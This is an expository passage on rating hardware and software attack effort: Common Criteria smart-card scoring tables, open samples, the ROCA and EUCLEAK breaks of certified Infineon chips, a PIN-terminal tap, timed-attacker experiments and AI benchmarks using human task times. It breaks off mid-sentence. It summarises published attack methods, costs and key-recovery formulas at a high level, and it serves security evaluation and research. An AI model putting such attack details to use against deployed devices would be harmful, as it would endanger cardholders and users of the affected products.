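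The basic model's sum leaves out attacks that depend on unlikely luck, though an evaluator can cite that dependence to justify a different rating. The sum also doesn't account for flaws that are each hard to exploit alone but may be easier in combination, because one can open the way to another. A product with such flaws can deserve a lower rating than any single flaw would suggest.

### Smart cards: scoring the discovery and the repetition separately

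Banks and other buyers of smart cards want to know how much effort an attack will take once somebody has published the method. Laboratories in the EU scheme rate attacks on these cards using *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It divides an attack into identification, the effort to find and demonstrate the attack, and exploitation, the effort to repeat it on another card. Evaluators score both and add the results. They assume that a different person repeats the attack by following a step-by-step script written by the discoverer.

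This is version 2 of the rules, dated February 2025, which builds on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The European Commission added it to the EU scheme in December 2025. ENISA's web page for the rules, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists it as the applicable version and lists nothing newer.

| Factor | Grade | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
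|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 | 0 |
| | proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | expert | 5 | 4 |
| | multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Equipment | none | 0 | 0 |
| | standard (up to €10,000) | 1 | 2 |
| | specialised (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | 4 |
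| | bespoke (over €200,000) | 5 | 6 |
| | multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |

Knowledge of the product adds at most 9 points for finding an attack, but rarely adds any for repeating it, since the script should already contain what the second attacker needs. The number of cards required adds at most 3 points for finding an attack and 6 for repeating it, and an attack that needs fewer than ten cards gets no points for this factor.

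The prices are for buying the equipment and do not represent the cost of an attack. A criminal may be able to rent a machine that costs €300,000 to buy, and ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider the "bespoke" grade in such cases. The agency expects to revise the bands as tools become cheaper. When the price of a type of machine drops below €200,000, attacks that depend on it lose up to four points.

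Repeating an attack scores nothing if the first attacker has extracted a master key that all the cards share, because the script then includes the key. ENISA acknowledges that its assumption of a freely shared script is a worst case, and that rival criminal organisations might not share their methods.

Evaluators give a card the highest rating against attacks that are too slow or destroy too many cards to be useful. The limit on time depends on how people use the card. An attack that takes a week is useless if the issuer blocks lost cards within days, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds keys that work throughout the system. Where a general limit is necessary, ENISA suggests three to five years. The limit on cards depends on how many the maker produces. For a run of 20,000, the limit is 1,025 cards for finding an attack and 248 for repeating it.

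The totals have their own ranges:

| Total | Card resists an attacker whose potential is | Highest level the card can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | no rating | none |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

These labels are easy to confuse with the general ones. The general methodology labels a 22-point attack High because an attacker needs High potential to carry it out. The smart-card scale labels a card open to a 22-point attack Enhanced-Basic, because that is the strongest attacker the card still resists.

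### Firing a laser at a chip

If an attacker shines a laser on a working chip at the right place and moment, the chip may miscalculate or skip an instruction, such as a check on whether the user is authorised. ENISA gives an invented example of such an attack on a vulnerable chip that is bare or in a simple package:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | under a month: 3 | under a week: 4 |
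| Expertise | proficient: 2 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Number of chips | fewer than ten: 0 | fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 8 | 10 |

The total of 18 means the chip resists only a Basic attacker. In two further examples, the same chip is in a package that is harder to open. If it lies between two circuit boards with resin in the gaps, an attacker is likely to destroy some chips while learning to expose one, and the total rises to 21. If it is glued to a second chip that it needs in order to work, the attacker also has to reconnect the two after separating them, and the total is 24. The maker gets these extra points only if it has declared the package to be part of the product. Even with them, the chip would fail at AVA_VAN.4.

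To reach the 31 points for AVA_VAN.5, an attack on the bare chip would have to be much harder. For example, an attack would score exactly 31 if an expert needed over a month to find it, another expert needed between a week and a month to repeat it, and both steps required a machine costing more than €200,000. Finding the attack would score 15 points and repeating it 16.

A point score means little without the table it came from. For hardware such as payment terminals, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) assigns 2 points if finding an attack requires an expert and 3 if repeating it does, while the smart-card table assigns 5 and 4. The ENISA document also defines time more precisely, with a day as 8 working hours, a week as 40 and a month as 180. Evaluators divide the hours that a machine runs unattended by three, because a computer can work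 around the clock.

Laboratories also use the smart-card table for products it was not designed for, because few accepted alternatives exist. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes the difficulties for an industry body that certifies secure components in phones and other connected devices. These devices usually have their own keys and get regular fixes, whereas smart cards often share keys and are hard to update. The main worry for smart cards is a physical attack. For connected devices, it is a remote attack that works on many devices at once, and the number of samples hardly matters for such an attack.

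Attacks on these devices also tend to need several flaws. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor that combined four. ENISA has evaluators score the whole path once, so expertise and equipment count only once however many flaws the attack needs. If an expert took just under a month to find each of four flaws, the time score for finding the attack would rise only from 3 points for one flaw to 5 for all four. O'Donoghue's list of what it takes to find a software flaw also includes AI agents, as a "new topic" under time.

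### Rating attacks that nobody has time to finish

ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, and testing a product built on an already certified chip to take one to three. But the smart-card table has a row for attacks that take more than four months, so high scores for time depend on estimates.

Evaluators often stop once they can show that an attack would work. If they have recovered part of a secret key, they work out how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by repeating the measurement or by trying all the remaining possibilities. Suppose one byte of a 16-byte key takes three days to recover, and every byte is equally hard. The whole key would take 48 days, so the evaluators can award the points for "over a month" after three days of work. They also commonly estimate, rather than measure, the effort to repeat an attack.

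Such an extrapolation needs evidence of how the time grows. For the row above four months, ENISA requires measurements or analysis that justify the scaling, and does not accept intuition or chance successes. A developer who disputes the result can ask for more tests beyond the planned workload. Developers have a reason to argue, because a higher score helps the product pass. The developer, the laboratory and the certification body discuss the final score, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. Researchers have since broken some certified products, so such judgements can be checked against actual attacks.

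The score also has to reflect an outsider's effort. A laboratory that has attacked ten similar chips will have scripts and experience that other attackers lack, so it must not base the score on its own speed. But the time spent inventing a new type of attack counts only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the technique as established, and the same attack on the same chip gets a lower score.

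### Test chips with the protections removed

A well-designed card may shut down permanently when it detects a laser. To find a weak spot, the evaluators would have to try the laser at many positions, times and energies, and could destroy many cards. They can save time with open samples, which are versions of the product that let them run their own test programs and bypass some of the protections. They can also use samples whose secret key they already know, so they can tell at once whether an attack has recovered it. They find the weak spot on these samples and then return to the real product.

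This gives the laboratory an advantage that most attackers lack, so ENISA requires two calculations. In one, the evaluators estimate what the attack would take without the special samples. In the other, they score the work they did and add points for how hard the samples are to obtain: 0 if anyone can get them, 2 if the developer provides them under a non-disclosure agreement, 5 if the developer restricts them to a few partners under strict contracts, and 9 if they never leave the developer. The lower total normally counts, since an attacker might steal the samples or collude with somebody who has them.

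Suppose that, without open samples, an expert with specialised equipment would need over four months and more than a hundred cards to find an attack. That scores 6 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 17 points for time, expertise, cards and equipment. With open samples, the evaluators found it in three weeks with five cards, which scores 3 + 5 + 0 + 3 = 11 points, plus the points for the open samples. Repeating the attack takes an expert up to a month with the same equipment and a few cards, which adds another 14 points.

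| Who can get the open samples | Total without them | Total with them | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms under a non-disclosure agreement | 31 | 27 | 27 |
| A few partners under strict contracts | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| Nobody outside the developer | 31 | 34 | 31 |

The card passes at AVA_VAN.5 only in the last case. Customers receive the same card in all three cases, and the result depends on how well the developer guards its test chips. ENISA expects the two totals to be close, and a large gap calls for further analysis.

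The rule has one exception. Evaluators ignore the lower total and rate the attack as impractical if it would be impractical without open samples, the public cannot get those samples, and the developer formally states that no card in the field has the function they provide. Evaluators must also consider "sibling products", which are similar chips already on sale with fewer protections. An attacker could buy one and practise on it, so an open sample is worth fewer points if a sibling can replace it.

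### Weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

Vulnerability analysis under the Common Criteria (AVA_VAN) excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm itself, even at level 5. Evaluators check that the product implements the algorithm correctly and test whether the secret key leaks through power consumption, timing or radio emissions. The algorithm's strength needs a separate estimate, which cryptographers express as a work factor, the number of computing steps in the best known attack.

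## Checking the ratings against products that were later broken

Outside researchers sometimes break a product that a laboratory has rated and publish how long the attack took and what equipment it needed. If they broke it with less effort than the product was supposed to withstand, the rating was too high.

### A bent paperclip against a $25,000 threshold

A shop's card terminal has to keep the customer's PIN secret. In the 2000s, Visa approved a terminal if it met any one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a bug to steal PINs would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours or set off an alarm. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two approved models that were widespread in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they had bought online for under $20 each. They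 concluded that neither model met any of the four conditions.

British cards and terminals of the time exchanged card details and the PIN unencrypted, so a tap on one data line gave a thief enough to make and use a magnetic-strip copy of the card. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached the line with a bent paperclip through a compartment meant for expansion cards. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushed in a needle. Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice, though a thief would also need a small circuit to record the data. The team repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme without triggering its tamper detection. Visa's conditions concern inserting a bug into a terminal, so its ten hours should be compared with the minutes needed to attach the tap, excluding the time the team spent looking for the weak spot.

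Both terminals protected the banks' and merchants' cryptographic keys fairly well. An industry insider told the team that the engineers who designed the individual parts had no guidance on how their parts fitted into the security of the whole system. The banks had also saved perhaps $1 a card, on 70 million accounts, by issuing cards that could not handle encrypted PINs. A survey carried out mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico's engineers, had already described this class of flaw about two years before the team warned the companies.

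APACS, the British banks' trade association, had said that the Ingenico terminal had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw certification in Britain, replied that a laboratory had evaluated the terminal but no certification body had certified it. APACS would not name the laboratory, and it kept the terminals in use, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. The case is strong evidence against Visa's approval process and the banks' private evaluation, but weaker evidence about certified products, because no certifier had checked the laboratory's work.

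### ROCA: at least five years in certified chips

The German company Infineon makes certified security chips for identity cards, passports and computers, and many of them reached EAL 5+. An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a grade from 1 to 7 that combines an AVA_VAN level with requirements on design, testing and other matters. In October 2017 researchers announced that they could use the public keys alone to work out the private keys that many of these chips generated.

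An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N has the private key. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that every prime from Infineon's library had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen or few hundred primes and is the same for all keys of a given size. Only k and a are secret. For a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has 37 bits and a has 62, so a prime contains only 99 bits of real uncertainty.

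The attacker guesses a, and a known algorithm then calculates k. A 2048-bit key would require about 2^255 guesses, which is far too many, but the team found that replacing M with one of its divisors reduced the number to about 2^34. At 0.212 seconds a guess, one processor core would need 140.8 years in the worst case and half that on average, but an attacker can divide the work among thousands of cores. A 1024-bit key takes one core at most 97 days. GBHackers, in *New Factorization Attack with Security Tokens*, reports that the researchers estimated the cost on rented Amazon computers at $76 for a 1024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2048-bit key. Experts had believed that factoring a sound 2048-bit key was infeasible at any price.

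The faulty code dated from 2012 at the latest, so it had gone unnoticed for at least five years. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw without the source code, from statistical patterns in keys they had exported from the chips. After they announced it, finding the attack took far less effort. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, describe rebuilding it before the full paper came out, with the help of a published tool that checked whether a key was vulnerable. The tool's code showed, for example, that dividing an Infineon N by 11 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, whereas sound keys leave all ten non-zero remainders equally often. They worked out the main ideas within a day, and within a week of part-time work they had software that ran 5 to 25% faster than the announced figures.

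Estimates of the cost to break differed widely even after the attack was known. Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards, which citizens could use to vote online, and an official statement called large-scale vote fraud inconceivable because of the expense. Bernstein and Lange traced this claim to an estimate of €80,000 a card, or €60 billion for all of them, and said real costs were thousands of times lower. Their own software showed a much smaller saving, although they saw room for further gains. Even at €80,000 a card, changing an election result would cost less than €60 billion, because an attacker would not need to break every card.

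Infineon pointed out that BSI, the German certification body, had certified the function, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. Vulnerability analysis excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms themselves, and a flawed method for choosing primes is close to being one. Nemec and colleagues also blamed the scoring, which gives extra points for a secret design and so discourages makers from letting outsiders review it. There had been an earlier warning when Heninger, van Someren and colleagues broke keys from Taiwanese identity cards with faulty random number generators (*Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, 2013).

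### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about 80 evaluations

In 2024 a French security researcher reported another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, this time in ECDSA, a method of making digital signatures. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, extracted the private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to prove their identity when logging in. Every ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, k, and anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the permanent private key d:

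d = (ks − h)/r mod n

Here r and s make up the signature, h is a digest of the signed message, and n is a public constant. To sign, the chip must compute the inverse of k, and in Infineon's library the timing of the steps depended on the secret values. Roche measured this timing with an electromagnetic probe held near the chip. The library hid k by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was short enough for an attacker to try every possibility.

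The attacker needs the device for a few minutes, with its plastic case open, and then about 24 hours of computing, which Roche thought more engineering could reduce to under an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used a €30,000 oscilloscope on the YubiKey but was confident that the cheaper one in the €10,000 setup would have been enough. Finding the attack was much harder and took two years, with long pauses. Roche gave up the project in the summer of 2023 and returned to it early in 2024. Most of the work was on a cheap smart card that had a similar chip and let him choose the keys. The attack worked on that card on 21 March 2024 and on the YubiKey 15 days later.

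Roche counted about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the affected chips between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for the security chips in computers and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. ENISA's current smart-card table gives a rough idea of how the attack would score:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | over four months: 6 | a day or a few days: 3–4 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient or expert: 2–4 |
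| Knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Number of devices | fewer than ten: 0 | fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | standard or specialised: 1–3 | standard or specialised: 2–4 |
| Subtotal | 12–14 | 7–12 |

The total is between 19 and 26, below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Even if both steps needed experts in several fields, the total would reach only 30. This rating is unofficial, and most of the evaluations used earlier versions of the rules, but the gap is too wide for one debatable entry to explain.

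If 80 independent evaluations each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.95^80, or less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much smaller than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is plausible because they covered the same library and the evaluators read the same literature, so they could share a blind spot. Eighty evaluations with the same blind spot give little more assurance than one. Roche quotes a 2020 paper which reported that people considered this inversion algorithm safe because nobody had published an attack of this kind on it.

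In 2021, Roche's company had used a similar attack to break an older chip from another maker, NXP, in Google's Titan security key. The attack needed about ten hours with the device and six hours of computing. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security firm NCC Group set out to repeat EUCLEAK in late 2024. An example from outside the Common Criteria is Omo and Rowley's 2025 attack on electronic safe locks, some of which had UL certificates.

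### Flaws reported in thousands of certified products

A few famous breaks cannot show whether higher-rated products are generally more secure. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and used software to match the products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, about 7% overall. The project was still running in March 2026 (CHESS, 2026).

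The 7% is hard to interpret. The software found a matching product entry in the database for only 684 certificates, and 362 is more than half of those. But the larger share is also misleading, because a product often gets an entry only after somebody reports a flaw in it. The researchers checked a sample of matches by hand and found that 89% were correct.

To test whether stricter evaluation goes with better results, the researchers used rank correlation, which is −1 if the products with higher grades always have fewer or milder flaws and 0 if there is no such pattern. They counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid:

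| Grade | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN level | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |

The grades barely predict how many flaws people will report, and the EAL figure for number of flaws could easily be due to chance. The AVA_VAN level accounts for about 12% of the variation in severity rankings (a correlation of −0.34), so Janovsky and colleagues overstate the link with severity when they call it strong.

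Even that 12% may not be due to evaluation. The severity score combines the harm a flaw can do with how easy it is to exploit, and a flaw that needs physical access scores lower than one that works over the internet. If highly rated products are more often hardware, their flaws would score as less severe regardless of how well the laboratory evaluated them. Some of the reported flaws may also be residual vulnerabilities, which do not contradict the rating.

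The statistics also leave out smart cards, the main products with AVA_VAN.5 ratings. Janovsky and colleagues excluded them because the database listed only two distinct smart-card flaws, ROCA and the one in the Titan key. The smart-card industry does not rely on this database to report flaws, and existing entries can be incomplete. The ROCA entry listed mostly laptops at first. The software linked it to 16 certificates and then found 119 more that referred to those 16. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the entry for EUCLEAK, lists Yubico's products, with only a note that other uses of Infineon's library "may also be affected".

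### Who pays the laboratory

In most Common Criteria evaluations, the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. Drimer and colleagues argued that manufacturers will pick whichever laboratory is cheapest and most lenient, so laboratories compete to be lenient. Certification bodies are supposed to prevent this by licensing laboratories, but the researchers believed that no certification body had ever withdrawn a licence, because the bodies feared undermining confidence in the system. GCHQ answered that its direct involvement in each certification counters any such pressure to lower standards. Janovsky and colleagues repeated the criticism 15 years later.

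The incentive is real, but nobody has shown that laboratories paid by manufacturers miss more flaws than others would, and the three cases do not settle the question. Academic researchers, who had no such conflict of interest, also missed EUCLEAK. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (2014) points out that the scheme does not require anyone to monitor how well certification works in practice, so the data for a fair comparison may not exist.

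Drimer and colleagues proposed a remedy similar to Schechter's standing reward. Anyone who found a vulnerability in a certified product that the public has to rely on would receive $10,000 for an EAL3 product or $100,000 for an EAL4 product. The certification body would pay the reward, so that it would lose money if a laboratory it regulates was careless.

### Adding up ranks

The scoring tables also have a mathematical weakness. "Layman", "proficient" and "expert" are ranks, which put attackers in order without measuring how far apart their skills are. Adding them to ranks for time and equipment therefore produces a number with no clear unit. Under the general table, a layman who works for six months with an ordinary computer scores 17, and so does a team of experts from several fields who need two weeks and a custom-built machine. The second attack could cost many times as much as the first.

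Labour cost is hours multiplied by pay. Adding points can stand in for this multiplication only if every doubling of the time adds the same number of points. In the general table, going from one month to two adds 3 points, but going from three months to six adds 7.

The total only places an attack in a broad band, so a different exchange rate would mainly affect attacks near a boundary, such as the firewall attack. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (2026), Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency call the methodology "too generic, abstract and subjective". They propose calculating attack potential automatically from the severity scores in public databases. This would make ratings faster and more consistent, but the limits of those scores would carry over to the ratings.

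### What the certifiers can answer

A certificate applies to one version of a product on one date, and a laboratory in 2012 could not have tested for an attack technique invented in 2024. But the flaws behind ROCA and EUCLEAK were present at every evaluation, and certification bodies renewed the certificates. BSI issued five certificates between 2012 and 2020 for one Infineon chip, the M7892 B11, which was available with both flawed libraries. It issued the last about three years after ROCA had drawn attention to Infineon's cryptography, when EUCLEAK was still undiscovered.

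A second defence is that groups of experts agree on the scoring rules and keep them up to date, so a laboratory cannot just invent a favourable score. These groups make laboratories more consistent with one another, but the score still cannot cover an attack that nobody in the group has thought of. A shared list of attacks may also make it more likely that every laboratory misses the same attack.

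The scheme also treats the scope of an evaluation and the repair of flaws as separate from the rating, which can be reasonable. For example, one certified smart card had a timing flaw called Minerva. The documents for its cryptographic software described a secure set of functions and a fast set without protection against timing leaks, and the card's developer had probably used the fast set by mistake. But a manufacturer can also narrow the scope to avoid difficult tests. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect to its local network.

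To study repairs, the same researchers read 25 official updates to certificates of products whose flaws came to light after certification. One update fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Several others included a claim that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, with the reasons given only in a confidential report. Infineon had a working fix for EUCLEAK about three months after Roche's warning, but owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so older keys remain vulnerable.

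### Counting breaks when nobody knows how many are missing

In all three cases, the rating was too high because the attackers used a route that the evaluators had overlooked or had not been asked to examine, not because they carried out the expected attack faster than predicted. A rating can therefore be a good estimate of the effort that known attacks require and still be far above the effort needed to break the product.

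Known flaws alone aren't enough to estimate how often ratings fail. The share of products with a known flaw equals the share that have a flaw multiplied by the chance that someone finds and reports it. About 7% of the certificates in the sec-certs data have a known flaw. That is equally consistent with a true share of about 14%, if outsiders have found half of the flawed products, and nearly 70%, if they have found a tenth.

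Failed attempts are missing too, because teams that fail seldom publish. If twenty skilled teams had tried to break certified chips and only Roche's had succeeded, the ratings would look fairly good. If Roche had not reopened the project in 2024, it would have been one more unrecorded failure, and the chips would still have no recorded break. Criminals and governments do not publish their successes either. Bernstein and Lange's best guess was that serious attackers had found the ROCA flaw years earlier and had been secretly using it.

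## Experiments in which recruited attackers are timed

An experimenter who recruits the attackers can record the failed attacks that public records leave out and the hours each attacker spent. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden began doing this in 1993, partly to find out whether effort behaves as the reliability theory assumes.

### Three phases of an attack

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from these experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase, they are still getting to know the system and seldom break in. *Security intrusion process* (1997) attributes any success at this stage to luck. In the standard attack phase, attackers try known methods and break in much more often. In the innovative attack phase, they have to devise their own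 methods, and breaches become rare again.

Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which implies a roughly constant hazard rate. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the methods of reliability engineering might work for security. In his thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, Jonsson more cautiously called an exponential model "not improbable". The caution is justified, because a small sample can fit several distributions. Even if the exponential is right, 25 intervals that average five hours are compatible with a true mean anywhere from 3.5 to 7.7 hours.

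The constant rate also holds in the phase that is least informative to the owner of a well-defended system. If students find ten known flaws in a network at a rate of one every five hours, and the owner repairs all ten, the next attacker starts in the innovative phase. Breaches are rare in that phase, so the five-hour average no longer applies.

### Thirteen students and 22 workstations

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. Twenty-two came to the briefing, but only 13 submitted a report. Their target was a network of 22 Sun workstations and one file server, which other people were using as normal. The researchers planted no flaws in it. Each student had an ordinary account and could get at the workstations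 but not the server.

The researchers set no deadline at first, because students who knew the end date might have worked differently as it approached. After about a month, the students were doing so little that the researchers announced the experiment would end in three weeks.

Breaking in was easy. Nine students restarted a workstation in a maintenance mode that gave them full control of it, and seven of them went on to take over the server. Six students ran a password-guessing program, and four of them found passwords. Another student recorded what users typed and collected 28 passwords, including the system owner's. The owner noticed almost nothing. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students already knew or could download software for.

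Measuring the effort was much harder. The students filled in forms before, during and after each attack, and the system logged more than 73,000 of their commands. Some students reported their time at the keyboard but not their planning time. Others worked on several attacks at once and couldn't divide the hours between them. The students also disagreed about what counted as a breach, so the totals of 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports mean little.

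Better forms would fix some of this, but researchers would still need a way to combine different kinds of effort. One password search ran on all 22 workstations for about 24 hours, using about 528 machine-hours but far less of a student's own time. A Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, takes some work to plant and then has no effect until a victim runs it, so the delay depends partly on the victim. Olovsson and colleagues found no satisfactory way to combine working time, machine time, skill and borrowed software into one number.

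Some students lost interest once they controlled the server, disappointed that it had been so easy. They might have reached the innovative phase if they had continued, so the experiment recorded little about that phase.

The method later became coursework. *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes a project in which undergraduates with no special knowledge of security spend 40 to 80 hours over about four weeks breaking into a system as often as they can, and report each intrusion and the effort it took. *On the modelling of preventive security based on a PC network intrusion* (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) reports on undergraduates who attacked a server and its network of personal computers instead.

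### Calculating the effort without any attackers

Each day, a French group calculated the mean effort to breach for a working network, without recruiting any attackers. *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche, 1999) covers nearly two years of monitoring a large system. An earlier report, *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, covers 13 months on a network with about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations.

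Their software searched the network for 13 types of known vulnerability, such as guessable passwords and files that anyone could alter. It then drew a graph in which each point is a set of privileges and each arrow is a way to get from one set to another. An attacker starts with an ordinary account and tries to gain the administrator's privileges. Every arrow has a success rate λ, so following it takes an average effort of 1/λ. The researchers used four grades of difficulty, with average efforts of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. They called these values "rather arbitrary".

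The mean effort for a single route is the sum of the mean efforts for its steps, but when there are several routes, it depends on how the attacker chooses between them. Ortalo and colleagues modelled one attacker who remembers every untried option and can go back to it, and another who considers only the options that the latest step opened up.

Suppose a network has one route to the administrator's privileges, with two steps of 10 units each, so the mean effort is 20 units. A user's mistake then opens a second route, with a first step of 10 units and a second of 1,000. If the attacker can go back and switch routes, the mean drops slightly, to 19.8. An attacker who cannot go back has an even chance of choosing the second route and having to finish it, so the mean rises to 510, which would count as a 25-fold increase in security even though the network has a new flaw.

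Twice during the 13 months, somebody set the wrong permissions on an important start-up file, which opened a path to the target for nearly every user. The number of paths grew so large that the software could not calculate the mean effort for the attacker who can go back. The mean effort rose for the attacker who cannot go back.

The daily figures could still alert an administrator to a change worth investigating, which was their main purpose. But the graph only combines effort values that the researchers assigned, so the figures are not measurements of effort. *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, a later set of slides by Deswarte and Kaâniche, lists the arbitrary values among the model's problems and adds, "We need real data!" Deswarte and Kaâniche proposed collecting it with honeypots, computers that researchers set up for criminals to attack. They expected to learn about attackers'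 methods this way, but not to get a plausible distribution of effort.

### Defence exercises and 260,000 computers

Attackers in cyber-defence exercises, in which one team attacks networks that others defend, are more skilled than those in a university course. Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, studied an international exercise with more than 100 participants. They used network traffic and the logs of attackers and observers to time 34 successful attacks. They then tested 18 formulas for predicting those times from the published severity scores of a system's flaws. None was accurate, though formulas that counted all the flaws did better than those that used only the worst one. This weakens the case for Malacario and colleagues' proposal to calculate Common Criteria attack potential automatically from severity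 scores.

Holm's largest study, *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years, instead of using an exercise or recruited attackers. A log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions better than an exponential one, and a Pareto distribution was a better fit for the time to the first intrusion. Both have more very long times than the exponential distribution. Intrusions also followed one another faster on computers that had already had several.

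These results do not necessarily contradict the Chalmers finding. Suppose every computer has a constant hazard rate, but half are compromised once a month on average and the other half once every hundred months. At first the average rate is about one intrusion per computer every two months. After a year, nearly all the computers without an intrusion are in the safer half, so the rate among them is about one every hundred months, although no computer has become safer. A mixture of many different rates can produce a Pareto distribution in this way. Holm's data also measure calendar time and include only detected intrusions, so they show how often computers are compromised rather than how much work it takes to compromise them.

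### Delaying someone who already has the program

A customer who wants to remove the licence check from a game or a video player can study their copy for as long as they like. In *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process*, Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2020) explain that software protection aims only to delay such attackers and make the attack too expensive to be worthwhile. Time is therefore the natural measure of success. But the field has no generally accepted way to evaluate a protection, and most vendors' licences forbid customers to publish the results of attacking their products.

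Designers often estimate the delay instead of measuring it. The software in *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2025) chooses protections using expert ratings and measures of code complexity. It simulates an attacker who spends imaginary units of effort, which nobody has converted into hours.

A few controlled experiments have timed attackers. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Viticchié et al., 2016), students attacked two programs, with and without a protection that merges separate variables into one. The protection cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth. This measure combines speed with the chance of success, so the result does not mean that an attack took six times as long. For example, the rate would also fall to a sixth if 90% of students succeeded in an hour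 without the protection and 45% succeeded in three hours with it.

A simple protection may hinder attackers more than a sophisticated one. *A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato and colleagues, 2014) reports five experiments with students from four universities. One protection replaced meaningful names in the code with meaningless ones. The other added opaque predicates, which are tests whose outcome the designer knows in advance but an attacker finds hard to work out, so the attacker wastes time on branches that never run. Changing the names hindered the students more than adding opaque predicates did.

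Both experiments used only students, so they do not show how long a professional would take. The comparison between two protections may apply to professionals better than the measured hours do, but even that is uncertain, because an expert with a tool that removes one protection automatically will lose almost no time to it, however long it delayed the students.

### Human hours as a yardstick for machines

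AI researchers now describe how hard a hacking task is by how long people take to complete it. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into small, deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. They rated each task by the fastest team's time, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

The fastest time can be far below a typical one. If 100 equally good teams work independently and each needs ten hours on average, with a constant hazard rate, the first will finish after about six minutes on average. The fastest time can also overstate the work, because the clock runs while a team is busy with other tasks.

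*HCAST* (Rein, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct approach by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. People with relevant skills spent more than 1,500 hours on 563 attempts at tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, under the same conditions as the AI systems. METR estimated that the tasks take people from one minute to more than eight hours.

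METR bases a task's length on the attempts that succeeded. This works well for short tasks, but it can badly understate the length of hard ones. Suppose that the hazard rate is constant and everyone gives up after eight hours:

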